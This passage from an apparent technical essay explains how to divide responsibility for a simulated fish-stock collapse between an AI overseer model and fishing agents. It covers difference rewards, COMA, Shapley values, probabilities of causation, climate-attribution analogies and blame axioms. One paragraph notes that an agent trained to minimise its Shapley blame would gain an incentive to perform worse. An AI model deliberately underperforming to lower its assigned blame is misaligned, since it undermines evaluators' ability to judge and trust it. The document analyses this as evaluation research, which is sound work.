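Replaying April showed that a quota of six tonnes rather than five raised the risk of collapse from 30% to 60% in that run. But the stock fell both because the overseer allowed large catches and because the fishing agents took them, so an evaluator may want to know how much of the harm to attribute to each.

Researchers who train teams of AI agents have a similar problem, called credit assignment. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn together and often receive only a single reward for the whole team. An agent that chose well then gets the same low reward as a teammate that ruined the result. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that a shared reward makes the learning signal very noisy, particularly in large teams, because the other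 agents may be trying out new actions at the same time.

### Difference rewards and COMA

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's solution is to give each agent a difference reward:

*Dᵢ* = *G*(everyone's actions) − *G*(the same actions, but with agent *i*'s replaced by a default)

Here *G* is the team's score. The second term does not depend on agent *i*'s action, so any change in that action that raises *Dᵢ* raises *G* by the same amount. According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, the subtraction also removes some of the noise from the other agents' activity.

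Agents learn much faster with difference rewards than with a shared reward. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents learning which night of the week to visit a bar took 5 times as long to reach the best result with the shared reward in one version of the problem, and more than 30 times as long in another. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each choose a bin for one item, to fill as few bins as possible. 72% of runs with difference rewards ended within one bin of the best result, compared with none of the runs with the shared reward.

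Difference rewards have two drawbacks, as Foerster and colleagues explain. Each agent's reward takes an extra simulation, and it is often unclear what the default action should be. Their own method, COMA, compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour instead:

*Aᵢ* = *Q*(*s*, *u*) − Σ πᵢ(*u′*) × *Q*(*s*, *u* with agent *i*'s action changed to *u′*)

*Q* is a neural network's estimate of the total future reward that the team can expect after taking the joint action *u* in state *s*. The sum runs over every action *u′* that agent *i* could have taken and weights each by πᵢ(*u′*), the agent's probability of choosing it. The other agents' actions at that moment stay the same. COMA did better than comparable methods at controlling teams of units in the video game StarCraft.

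### Why a good training signal can be a poor verdict

Both methods can be used to score April's quota of six tonnes. If we replace the reward with the risk of collapse, a positive score means harm. The difference reward subtracts the 30% risk under the default quota of five tonnes from the 60% risk under six, which gives a score of 30 percentage points. COMA subtracts the risk when the overseer decides afresh, which was 35%, and gives a score of 25 points.

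Suppose a more reckless overseer would have set six tonnes every time. Its average is then 60%, and COMA gives the decision a score of zero. This does no harm in training, where zero means the action was no better or worse than the agent's average. But if the score were used to assign responsibility, it would clear the overseer of a mistake it always makes, as tracking the risk through a run can also do.

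*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the baseline used in training can be anything that does not depend on the agent's action, because subtracting it does not bias the direction of learning. The agent only has to learn which of its actions are better than others. Attributing an outcome to the agent also requires knowing the size of its effect, which depends on the baseline.

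Wolpert and colleagues simulated people who each had to choose three of four formats for their music. One set of difference rewards compared each person's choice with having no formats at all, which is close to that person being absent. Another compared it with having all four, which the rules did not allow. The second set worked far better. An evaluator could not judge an overseer against a baseline like this, because no overseer could have behaved that way.

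### The Shapley value on the lake

To divide the harm between the overseer and the fishing agents, the evaluator needs a reference for each. The overseer's reference is still the fixed quota. The fishing agents' reference could be 20 simple programs that take exactly what the quota allows. The evaluator already has runs with the actual agents under both the actual overseer and the fixed quota, and adds 20 runs with the programs under each.

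| | Programs that obey the quota | Actual fishing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | 2 of 20 collapse (0.1) | 4 of 20 (0.2) |
| Model as overseer | 6 of 20 (0.3) | 12 of 20 (0.6) |

The risk is 0.1 with the overseer and the fishing agents both at their reference and 0.6 with both as they actually were, which leaves 0.5 to divide. Difference rewards subtract the risk with only one party at its reference, which gives the overseer 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the fishing agents 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. These add up to 0.7 rather than 0.5 because each includes the 0.2 of risk that arises only when both are as they actually were.

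The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. The players switch from their reference to their actual behaviour one at a time, and each gets the change that its own switch causes. The results are then averaged over every possible order:

overseer first: 0.1 → 0.3 → 0.6, so the overseer gets 0.2 and the fishing agents 0.3

fishing agents first: 0.1 → 0.2 → 0.6, so the fishing agents get 0.1 and the overseer 0.4

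The overseer's share is therefore 0.3 and the fishing agents' is 0.2. For *n* players, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every group of players that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of the group, and *v*(*S*) is the outcome when only that group behaves as it actually did. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

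Shapley proved that only one method of division satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: a player that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if an outcome is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

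With 20 runs per combination, each share has a 95% interval of about ±0.18, and the axioms do not reduce this uncertainty. The difference between the two shares is 0.1 ± 0.27, so we cannot tell from these runs whether the overseer or the fishing agents contributed more.

Replacing the model with the fixed quota lowers the risk by 0.4 with the actual fishing agents and by 0.2 with the obedient programs. The overseer's 0.3 is the average of these two effects, not the effect of any change that the evaluator could make. An evaluator deciding whether to replace the model needs the 0.4.

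### Equal shares in opposite situations

Suppose that either the model's quotas or the fishing agents' behaviour would be enough to destroy the stock. Or suppose that collapse requires both.

| | Neither actual | Only the overseer | Only the fishing agents | Both | Difference reward for each | Shapley share for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

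When either player alone is enough to collapse the stock, difference rewards give both players zero, even though the stock would have survived if both had followed their reference. The Shapley value corrects this by giving each a half. But it also gives each a half when the collapse requires both players, and that situation needs a different remedy, because replacing the overseer saves the stock whenever both are needed but not when either is enough. An evaluator who reports Shapley shares should therefore also report the outcome of each combination.

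Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, a method for explaining the behaviour of agent teams, tries to fill this gap by adding measures of how agents affect one another. For a pair of agents, the synergy score is

σ = *Y*(both) − *Y*(neither) − φ₁ − φ₂

where *Y* is the outcome and each φ is the change when that agent alone follows a baseline policy, as in a difference reward. Weinberg interprets a positive score as cooperation or complementarity, and a negative one as interference or redundancy.

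The formula gives the wrong sign. On the lake, the overseer and the fishing agents add 0.2 and 0.1 to the risk separately but 0.5 together, so each makes the other more harmful. Yet the score is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.2, which would mean that they interfere with each other or are redundant. This happens because both φs already contain the joint effect, so the formula subtracts it twice. The signs are also reversed in the table above, where the score is +1 when either player is enough and −1 when both are needed. A simpler measure is the interaction, 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = +0.2, which has the right sign in all three cases.

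MACIE's more useful addition is speed. It learns a causal model from recorded runs and simulates the alternatives in that model, which took an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset in tests on four scenarios with 90 episodes in total. However, this means trusting the learned model in situations that the recordings may not contain. If the lake's overseer never closed the fishery, for example, the model can only extrapolate how the fishing agents would react to a closure. Weinberg's abstract cites the average size of the attributions and their small standard deviation as evidence of accuracy, but these show only that the estimates are consistent.

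### Who counts as a player

The environment can be a player too. Splitting the same 80 runs by weather gives eight combinations:

| | Mild weather | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota, obedient programs | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model, obedient programs | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Fixed quota, actual fishing agents | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Model, actual fishing agents | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The risk is 0.1 in the mildest case and 0.9 in the worst. The Shapley value averages each factor's added risk over the six possible orders, which divides the difference of 0.8 into 0.3 for the overseer, 0.2 for the fishing agents and 0.3 for the drought.

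The overseer and the drought are not equally to blame, because the overseer could have lowered quotas in response to the drought, whereas the weather did not depend on the overseer's decisions. For most purposes, it is better to take the weather as given and divide the harm separately in each condition. The overseer's share is then 0.5 in drought and 0.1 in mild weather, and the fishing agents' shares are 0.3 and 0.1.

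The shares also depend on whether the 20 fishing agents count as one player or as 20. Suppose the stock collapses only if the overseer sets loose quotas and all 20 agents overfish. The overseer then makes a difference only in the orders where it comes last, so its share is a half if the agents count as one player and 1/21, or less than 5%, if they count separately. If loose quotas and any 10 overfishing agents were enough, the overseer's share with the agents counted separately would be 11/21, or 52%.

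Each of the 21 players in that example can prevent the collapse alone, so the symmetry axiom requires equal shares of 1/21. But an overseer differs from the fishermen because its quotas influence how much they all catch. Treating each player's behaviour as an independent variable leaves out that influence.

### When the overseer acts only through others

The problem is worse when the players are recorded actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for every action that led to an extreme event, such as a burst of market volatility, in simulated societies of 10 or 20 language-model agents. To measure the effect of a group of actions, they reran the simulation with those actions as recorded and replaced all the others with actions that experts had labelled safe. The agents could not respond to any resulting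 changes in the simulated world.

On the lake, this method would give the overseer a share of exactly zero, unless the software enforced the quotas. Every catch would be either the recorded one or a safe one, whatever the quota, so changing a quota would not change any catch. The fishing agents would get all the blame, even if they had only done what the overseer allowed.

Tang and colleagues checked their scores by replacing the highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measuring how much the risk fell. In a simulated economy whose agents ran on GPT-4o mini, replacing the top three actions lowered the risk by 36%, while replacing three random actions raised it by 3.5%. The method did worse with Qwen-Plus agents, where replacing the top three raised the risk by 32%. The check also prevents agents from responding, so even a perfect result would not show what would have happened if they could.

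The lake calculation avoids this problem because its players are policies. When the evaluator replaces the model with the fixed quota, the fishing agents see the new quotas and adjust their catches, so the 0.4 includes their reactions. Dividing that effect can still mislead. Suppose the interaction of 0.2 arises because the model's erratic quotas provoke the agents to cheat. The Shapley value assigns half of it to the fishing agents, although they would not have cheated under the fixed quota.

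A third of the overseer's share (0.1 of the 0.3) also comes from runs with obedient programs, which the company may never intend to use. If the evaluator had chosen greedier programs as the reference, the overseer's share could be different even though the company would deploy the same system. An evaluator can justify including a combination that never occurs in practice if they need it to answer a real question, such as whether stricter enforcement would make the model safe. Otherwise, including it makes the result partly arbitrary.

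### Following one decision through the agents and the environment

Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the effect of a single decision by the route it takes to the outcome. Changing an action can affect the outcome because it changes the world directly, because it changes what the agents do afterwards, or both. Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, whom a clinician treats with the help of an AI. The treatment failed, and the researchers examined the clinician's choice at step 10 to follow the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. They compared three versions of events:

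1. In the recorded run, the patient gets ventilation and the treatment fails, so the chance of success is 0.
2. The patient gets vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and everything afterwards responds naturally. The chance of success is 82%.
3. The patient gets ventilation, as in the recorded run, but the clinician and the AI then act as they would have after vasopressors. The chance of success is about 37.4%.

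The gap between the first and third versions is the total agent-specific effect, the part that passes through the later actions of all the agents. Going from the second version to the third gives the reverse state-specific effect. It measures what happens when the original treatment is restored but the agents still act as if it had changed. The theorem is

total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

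For this patient, the total effect is 0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446). The reverse effect is negative because restoring the original treatment lowers the chance of success, so subtracting it adds 0.446 to the total. The agents' later actions therefore account for 45.6% of the total effect and the patient's state for 54.4%. All these figures rely on assumptions about the hidden random draws, as does any counterfactual about a single run.

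The whole 0.82 is an effect of the clinician's decision, and the percentages describe only how that effect reached the patient. The state's 54.4% therefore does not mean that the environment caused that share of the failure. An evaluator who read it as evidence for the environment explanation would excuse the decision for the harm it did most directly.

Like the division between policy and drought, the split also depends on the order of the changes. The theorem changes the agents' later actions first and the state second, so any joint effect of the two counts towards the state. One could equally start by changing the treatment while keeping all later actions as recorded. In a second environment, the result of that calculation and the total agent-specific effect did not add up to the total effect, which is why the theorem uses the reverse effect.

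Next, they use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part of the effect among the agents. To measure a group's effect, they let its members act as they would have after the changed decision, while the other agents repeat their recorded actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced this quantity, the agent-specific effect, in their earlier work on the same kind of sepsis simulation. For this patient, their figures imply that the AI's later responses account for about 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's own later actions for about 19.1%.

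The researchers tested the method on 600 failed treatments by trying every alternative action and keeping the 8,728 that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The separate effects of the clinician and the AI did not add up to their combined effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The Shapley shares always add up by definition, so that is not evidence that they are sensible. Better evidence is that the clinician's share fell as the researchers increased the clinician's trust in the AI, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. Because the researchers kept only actions with very large effects, the test is less informative about decisions that shift the odds slightly.

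### The planner that got no share

The second environment is more like the lake example. A language model, the planner, tells two other agents, the actors, which objects to pick up and where to deliver them. Triantafyllou and colleagues forced one actor to disobey the planner and pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point. Yet that actor accounted for all of the agent-specific effect and the planner for none.

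The planner gets zero because of how the method measures groups. If only the planner responds to the change, it gives a new instruction, but the actor repeats its recorded movements and the reward stays the same. If only the actor responds, it moves as it would have in the changed world, where it had already received the new instruction, so adding the planner's response changes nothing. The researchers explain that the planner cannot directly influence the state of the environment.

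An overseer that only sets quotas is in the same position. Suppose a false stock report in May leads it to raise the quota in June, and the fishing agents catch more. If the evaluator traces the effect of the false report, it assigns all of that effect to the fishing agents and none to the June quota. That correctly describes whose actions removed the fish, but it is a poor answer to whose decision led to the larger catch.

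The researchers also changed one of the planner's own instructions to tell the actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same as when they forced the actor to do so, but now all of it passed through the actor's later actions and none through the environment. The effect of changing a lake quota would also pass entirely through the agents, because a quota affects the fish only through what the agents catch. The method could be more informative about an overseer that can also change the lake directly, for example by releasing young fish. For quotas alone, the total effect of replacing or replaying the overseer's decisions remains the better measure of its influence.

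### How far these methods scale

An exact Shapley calculation requires the outcome for every possible group of players, and each additional player doubles the number of groups. The overseer and 20 separate fishing agents form 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, groups, which would take about 42 million runs at 20 runs each. Treating the fishing agents as one player reduces this to four groups and 80 runs, half of which the evaluator already had.

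The usual alternative is to sample some of the orders. Tang and colleagues compared sampled values with exact ones in societies of 4 agents over 5 steps, which gave 20 actions. With 1,000 samples, the two were typically almost identical. Their main experiments used the same number of samples for roughly 270 to 410 actions, for which they could not compute exact values.

A difference reward for each agent takes much less computation and may be enough for deciding which agent to fix. *Agents that Matter* tested this by improving the prompt of whichever agent ranked highest. Teams succeeded 48.0% of the time when the ranking came from changing one agent's prompt at a time, and 49.1% when it came from Shapley values for the same kind of change. The simpler method used 79% fewer tokens. A ranking based on removing agents did worse, at 44.2%, because an agent that the team cannot do without may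 have little room for improvement. In the lake case, a company planning to rewrite the overseer's instructions should therefore compare the old instructions with the new ones, not with having no overseer.

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) studied 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. It puts the limit of earlier Shapley methods at about 1,000 agents. Its method uses Aumann–Shapley, a continuous version of the Shapley value. It gradually changes every user's characteristics from a baseline to their observed values and adds up how much each user's change affects the outcome along the way. For a million users, this took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for ordinary sampling.

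The method is fast because it never reruns anything, but it requires the outcome to be a formula, such as one that combines users' average numbers of followers, posts and replies. The lake has no such formula, since collapse depends on how language models respond to quotas and to one another, which only further runs can show. The paper also states that a large share is not a claim of counterfactual causation.

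The results depended on the baseline even at this scale. In a test with 10,000 users, the paper compared a baseline of zero with one based on the first day of data. The ten highest-ranked users stayed mostly the same, but the full rankings had a correlation of only about 0.1.

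## Judging whether the overseer caused one particular bad outcome

Suppose the fishery's owners demand compensation for one collapse. The model's policy raises the risk of collapse from 20% under the fixed quota to 60%, but this collapse might have happened under the quota too.

### From a raised risk to a probable cause

The attributable fraction is the share of an outcome's probability under the overseer that disappears under the comparison policy:

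1 − *p*(π₀, *E*) / *p*(π, *E*) = 1 − 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.67

It is tempting to read this as a 67% chance that the model caused the collapse. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, explain when that reading is justified. They distinguish two quantities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the stock would have survived under the fixed quota, given that it collapsed with the model in charge.
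- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the stock would have collapsed with the model in charge, given that it survived under the fixed quota.

Suppose there are 100 seeds, each of which fixes every random draw. The stock collapses on 60 of them under the model and on 20 under the quota. If all 20 are among the 60, the quota would have saved the stock on 40 of those 60 seeds, and the probability of necessity is 0.67. If none are among the 60, the quota would have saved it on all 60, and the probability is 1. Counting collapses separately under each policy doesn't show how many seeds are in both groups. The stock survives under the quota on the other 80 seeds. By the same reasoning, it would collapse under the model on 40 to 60 of these, so the probability of sufficiency is between 0.50 and 0.75.

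With *p*₁ for the risk under the model and *p*₀ for the smaller risk under the quota, the general bounds are

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ necessity ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) ≤ sufficiency ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

These bounds require that the choice of overseer has nothing to do with how a run would otherwise turn out, which holds here because the evaluator made that choice. Both probabilities equal their lower bounds, 0.67 and 0.50, if we also assume monotonicity, which on the lake means that the model never saves a stock that would have collapsed under the quota. Without monotonicity, the attributable fraction is only a lower bound on the probability of necessity.

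The matched pairs fit this assumption, because the stock also collapsed under the model on all four seeds where it collapsed under the quota. But 20 pairs without an exception are compatible with exceptions on up to 14% of seeds, which would raise the probability of necessity to 0.90. The language models' wording also differed within each pair, so the two runs did not share all their randomness. Exceptions are easy to imagine, since an overseer that reads the stock reports might close the fishery after a terrible breeding season, while a fixed quota would stay the same.

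Knowing more about the run can narrow the range even without assuming monotonicity. In 100 seeds with a drought, the stock would collapse about 90 times under the model and 30 times under the quota. It must collapse under both in at least 20 seeds, so the quota could have saved the stock in at most 70 of the 90.

| | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Weather ignored | 0.67 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
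| Mild weather | 0.67 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Drought | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.86 to 1 |
| Average over both, using the weather | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.63 |

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a general way to tighten such bounds with partial causal knowledge.

Courts have often treated a doubled risk as enough for legal responsibility. The probability of necessity is then at least 0.5, which corresponds to "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative, because the probability can exceed 0.5 even when the risk has less than doubled. The model triples the risk, but the 20 pairs give the attributable fraction a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.85, so the model may not meet the standard. About 80 pairs with the same proportions would put the whole interval above 0.5.

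### How climate scientists attribute a single heatwave

Climate scientists use the same quantities to judge whether greenhouse gas emissions caused a particular heatwave. They cannot rerun the Earth, so they compare simulations with and without human influence. Carbon Brief's *The evolving science of extreme weather attribution* describes the first well-known example, a study of the 2003 European heatwave. The researchers counted how often the summer temperature crossed a threshold in each set of simulations, and concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of crossing it.

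Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) returned to this heatwave in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, taking its yearly probability as 0.008 with emissions and 0.0008 without. Assuming monotonicity, the probability of necessity is 0.9 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.0072. Emissions were very likely necessary for the heatwave but almost certainly not sufficient, since even a warmer climate rarely produces such a summer. The 0.9 is illustrative, because the researchers picked both yearly probabilities from wide, overlapping ranges.

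The answer also depends on the definition of the event. For at least one such heatwave in 200 years, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both about 0.8, if the yearly risks stay constant. Similarly, suppose the company puts the model in charge of five separate lakes and defines the event as at least one collapse. The risk is 99% under the model and 67% under the quota, so assuming monotonicity, the probability of necessity falls to 0.32 and the probability of sufficiency rises to 0.97. Raising the collapse threshold from 10% to 20% of the unfished stock, as in the earlier example, would lower the attributable fraction for a single lake from 0.67 to 0.29.

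The choice of outcome matters in real floods too. *Attributing the July 2021 Ahr flood across the hydrological impact chain* (Nguyen, Merz and colleagues, 2026) found that climate change made the depth of flooding in this German valley 1.3 times as likely (an attributable fraction of 0.23), but high losses to homes only 1.15 times as likely (0.13). An evaluator would likewise get different answers for the stock's collapse and for the hunger that followed.

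Recent heatwave studies can produce much larger fractions. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) reports that the daytime heat of June 2026 would have been about 10 times less likely in 2003, and the night-time heat more than 100 times less likely. The attributable fractions are therefore about 0.9 and more than 0.99, measured against the climate of 2003 rather than one without emissions.

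Sometimes such studies find no clear effect. At least 99 people died in the 2026 floods in the Indian state of Assam. World Weather Attribution's *Flood impacts in Assam driven by high exposure and structural vulnerability* (2026) found that warming had not materially changed the odds of the rainfall, although the data and models were poor. Rain that heavy falls there about once every two years, or more often. The researchers gave more weight to deforestation, poor drainage and building on exposed land. An overseer's evaluator should be equally ready to find that the overseer made little difference.

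Most of these methods estimate how the odds of a type of event have changed. Others, called storylines, re-simulate one particular event in a cooler climate. Some storylines impose the winds that occurred and measure how much less severe the event would have been. These storylines cannot show whether the event became more likely, because they take the weather pattern as given. *The need for multi-method extreme event attribution* (Thompson, Ermis and Athanase, 2026) recommends combining the two approaches.

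One method found that climate change made the 2021 heatwave in western North America 150 times more likely, while another found that it made the heatwave only 8 times more likely. Both estimates nevertheless imply an attributable fraction of at least 0.87. For the rainfall of Storm Boris in 2024, one method found that the likelihood had doubled and another found no change, although all four studies compared found that the rain had become heavier. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) calls for more studies that apply several methods to the same event.

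An evaluator can use the same method in simulated societies, counting threshold crossings with and without the suspected cause. The evaluator has an advantage there, because the simulated lake is the system under test and not an approximation of a real one. The evaluator can also apply the storyline method by replaying the simulation with the same random draws for weather and breeding, then measuring how early the stock collapsed or how low it fell.

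The argument for monotonicity is weaker for an overseer. Hannart and colleagues find it physically unrealistic that emissions would prevent a heatwave that would otherwise have occurred. But an overseer reacts to events, so it may save some stocks and destroy others. The evaluator should therefore report the full range for necessity unless there is a good reason to rule out such rescues.

### When the but-for test fails

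An evaluator with enough control over a simulation can replay the run to test whether the stock would have collapsed but for a particular decision. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well when one decision made the difference, but it can fail when there are several causes or when the decision was to do nothing.

Suppose the overseer loosens the quota in the same month as an inspector agent stops checking catches, and either change alone would have destroyed the stock. If the evaluator reverses only one of them, the stock still collapses, so neither change passes the test.

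Now suppose the overseer raises the quota in April, but would have raised it in May if it hadn't already. Without the April increase, the May increase would have made the stock collapse anyway. In such cases, which philosophers call pre-emption, the April decision fails the but-for test even though it caused the collapse.

Omissions cause the opposite problem, because the test then counts too many causes. As with the unwatered flowers, everyone who could have prevented the harm counts as a cause, not only an overseer that ignored six months of bad reports.

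Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation deals with the first two cases. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) sets out the definition's latest version, which allows a cause to consist of several actions, as long as no smaller set would do. The evaluator changes those actions and may hold others fixed at what they actually were. In the first example, the loose quota and the missing inspections together form a cause. In the second, the evaluator removes the April quota increase but keeps the overseer's actual decision in May not to raise the quota again. The stock survives, so the April increase is a cause.

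The definition can treat inaction as one of an agent's choices, so leaving a quota unchanged can be a cause like any other decision. Whether it counts as a cause still depends on the overseer's duties.

Hana Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how close an agent came to making the difference alone. It is *m*/*k*, where *m* is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and *k* is the total number of actions in the cause plus the number held fixed. If several causes qualify, the degree is the largest of their values.

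| What happened on the lake | But-for test on the overseer's decision | Halpern–Pearl definition | Overseer's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose quota and no inspections, either one enough | Not a cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| April increase, with a May increase in reserve | Not a cause | A cause | 1/2 |
| Six months of inaction, when a cut would have saved the stock | A cause, along with other agents' inaction | A cause, if a cut was the overseer's duty | 1 |

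These degrees need not add up to 1, unlike Shapley shares. Suppose the stock collapses only if the overseer sets loose quotas and at least 10 of the 20 agents overfish, and all 20 do. The overseer could have prevented the collapse alone, so its degree is 1. With loose quotas, at least 11 agents would have had to hold back to prevent it, so each agent's degree is 1/11. These degrees reflect the overseer's greater control better than shares that must add up to 1.

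### Causes in a sequence of decisions

Holding other agents' actions fixed can give strange results when those agents were reacting to the overseer. Suppose the overseer must close either the north or the south half of the lake. It closes the north, and the fishing agents empty the south. If we hold the agents' actions fixed, closing the south would have saved the fish stock, so the overseer's choice is a cause of the loss under the Halpern–Pearl definition. But the agents went south only because the north was closed. If the overseer had closed the south, they would have emptied the north, so neither choice would have saved the stock.

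Triantafyllou and colleagues use a similar example, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. They show that this problem remains even if the evaluator considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Under this extended definition, nothing in the example counts as a cause, not even the poisoning.

Their own definition starts with a minimal set of actions that, if changed together, would have prevented the outcome. An action in the set counts as a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the altered run. The other actions in the set are background conditions. In the pre-emption example, the April increase is a cause, while the May decision is background because the overseer would have faced a different situation by then. In the example with two halves, only the fishing agents'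 actions are causes.

The researchers tested these definitions on a card game between two teams of two, using 50 games at each of five lengths, all of which the team under study failed to win. In six-round games, the team's two agents made 12 decisions between them. In most of these games, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted as causes at least two decisions that were background by the researchers' standard, and the but-for definition counted at least three. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility in any one game by a total of at most 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility.

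Even a simple five-round game that ended 0–0 had 19 explanations, each a different combination of causes, alternative actions and background conditions. Most of the responsibility shifted from one agent to the other as the method took more of this information into account. An evaluator who reports a single degree of responsibility for the lake should therefore also say which causes that figure includes.

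The degree of responsibility can also be lower for an agent that acts more recklessly. In the pre-emption example, the overseer's degree is 1/2 because the evaluator has to hold the overseer's May decision fixed. If the overseer had not planned a second increase, its degree for the same April decision would have been 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own background actions out of *k*, which gives 1 in both cases.

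Their method assumes that the evaluator knows every random draw and every agent's policy, and it searches exhaustively through alternative actions. That was possible for a short card game with simple players. For a lake with 21 language-model agents, an evaluator could realistically test only a few suspected decisions, and random draws the evaluator couldn't see would make some of the results uncertain.

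### Blame rules that conflict

No formula for dividing blame among all the agents has every fairness property an evaluator may want. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proves that no formula can satisfy three of the Shapley value's axioms (efficiency, symmetry and null player) and also guarantee that an agent never gets more blame for switching to a better policy while the others keep theirs.

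The loss they divide is the difference between the best average result the agents could have achieved together and the average result their policies achieve. The proof therefore concerns blame for policies, not for a single event.

| Method | Adds up to the whole loss | Never exceeds the whole loss | Never adds blame for an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution: what the agent could have improved alone | No | No | Yes |
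| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf index: like Shapley, but with different weights | No | No | No |
| Average participation: the researchers' own method | No | Yes | Only if the same agents still matter |

The fifth method tested never assigns a group more blame than the loss that group could have avoided, and it often assigns very little blame in total.

In one of their experiments, a second agent acted much like an overseer. It could override the first agent's moves, at a penalty, and planned its interventions using a model of how the first agent behaved. The second agent performed best when that model was accurate, but the Shapley value did not assign it the least blame in that case. An agent trained to minimise its Shapley blame would therefore have a reason to perform worse. Marginal contribution and average participation did not have this problem.

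In another experiment, with four agents, marginal contribution had the same weakness as difference rewards. The blame it assigned added up to more than the whole loss when any one agent could have fixed the problem alone, and it assigned no blame when at least two had to change together.

For the lake, the choice depends on how the company will use the scores. To train or reward the overseer, it needs a formula that never adds blame for an improvement. If it only wants to explain the whole loss, the Shapley value is more suitable.

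The researchers also argue that an agent should not receive more blame just because the evaluator is unsure how the agents behave. They name this requirement after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An evaluator can meet the requirement by calculating the blame for every plausible version of the agents' behaviour and reporting the lowest figure, though this will often assign too little blame. The evaluator would then use the lower end of an estimate when deciding how much to blame the overseer, but not when deciding whether the overseer is safe to deploy.

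### What the overseer could have foreseen

A decision can cause a collapse without being a mistake. Chockler and Halpern therefore separate responsibility, which depends on what actually happened, from blame, which also depends on what the agent believed about the situation.

In the lake run replayed earlier, raising the April quota from five tonnes to six increased the risk of collapse from 30% to 60%. Those figures were calculated from the true state of the lake, which the overseer may not have known. Suppose the March report greatly overstated the stock. The evaluator can collect saved states from many runs in which the overseer would have received the same report, weight them by how often they occur, and continue each one under each quota. If the average risk is 10% with five tonnes and 12% with six, the decision raised the foreseeable risk by only 2 percentage points.

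The overseer's blameworthiness for that decision would be at most 0.02 by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, even though the decision doubled the actual risk. Whoever supplied the report might then bear most of the fault, unless the overseer could easily have checked the figures.

Even with accurate reports, a sound decision can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a quota of six tonnes carries a 5% risk of collapse and five tonnes a 4% risk, and the larger catch is worth the added risk. The fish then breed unusually badly and the stock collapses, but in an exact replay with five tonnes it survives. The six-tonne quota caused the collapse, but choosing it was reasonable. A bad decision can also turn out well. In the run replayed earlier, the stock survived in 16 of the 40 continuations with six tonnes, but if the overseer could have foreseen the 60% risk, the decision was equally bad in all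 40.

The law does not always excuse someone because harm was unlikely. Hannart and colleagues describe a person who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted public place and hits someone a kilometre away. The chance of hitting anyone was tiny, so the shot was nowhere near sufficient for the injury, but it was almost certainly necessary. Hannart and colleagues expect a court to convict the shooter. A measure of blame based only on the increase in risk would give the shooter a very low score. An evaluator who thinks that score is too low should also consider how serious the possible harm was and whether the overseer had a good reason to take the risk.

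### Judging the policy or the outcome

The strongest argument for judging the policy is that outcomes depend heavily on luck. If two copies of the model each manage one lake, the stock collapses in exactly one lake 48% of the time. Judging by outcomes would then blame one copy and clear the other, although they are the same model. The fixed quota would also look like a failure on one lake in five. Repeated runs are far more informative than any single collapse when deciding whether to keep the model.

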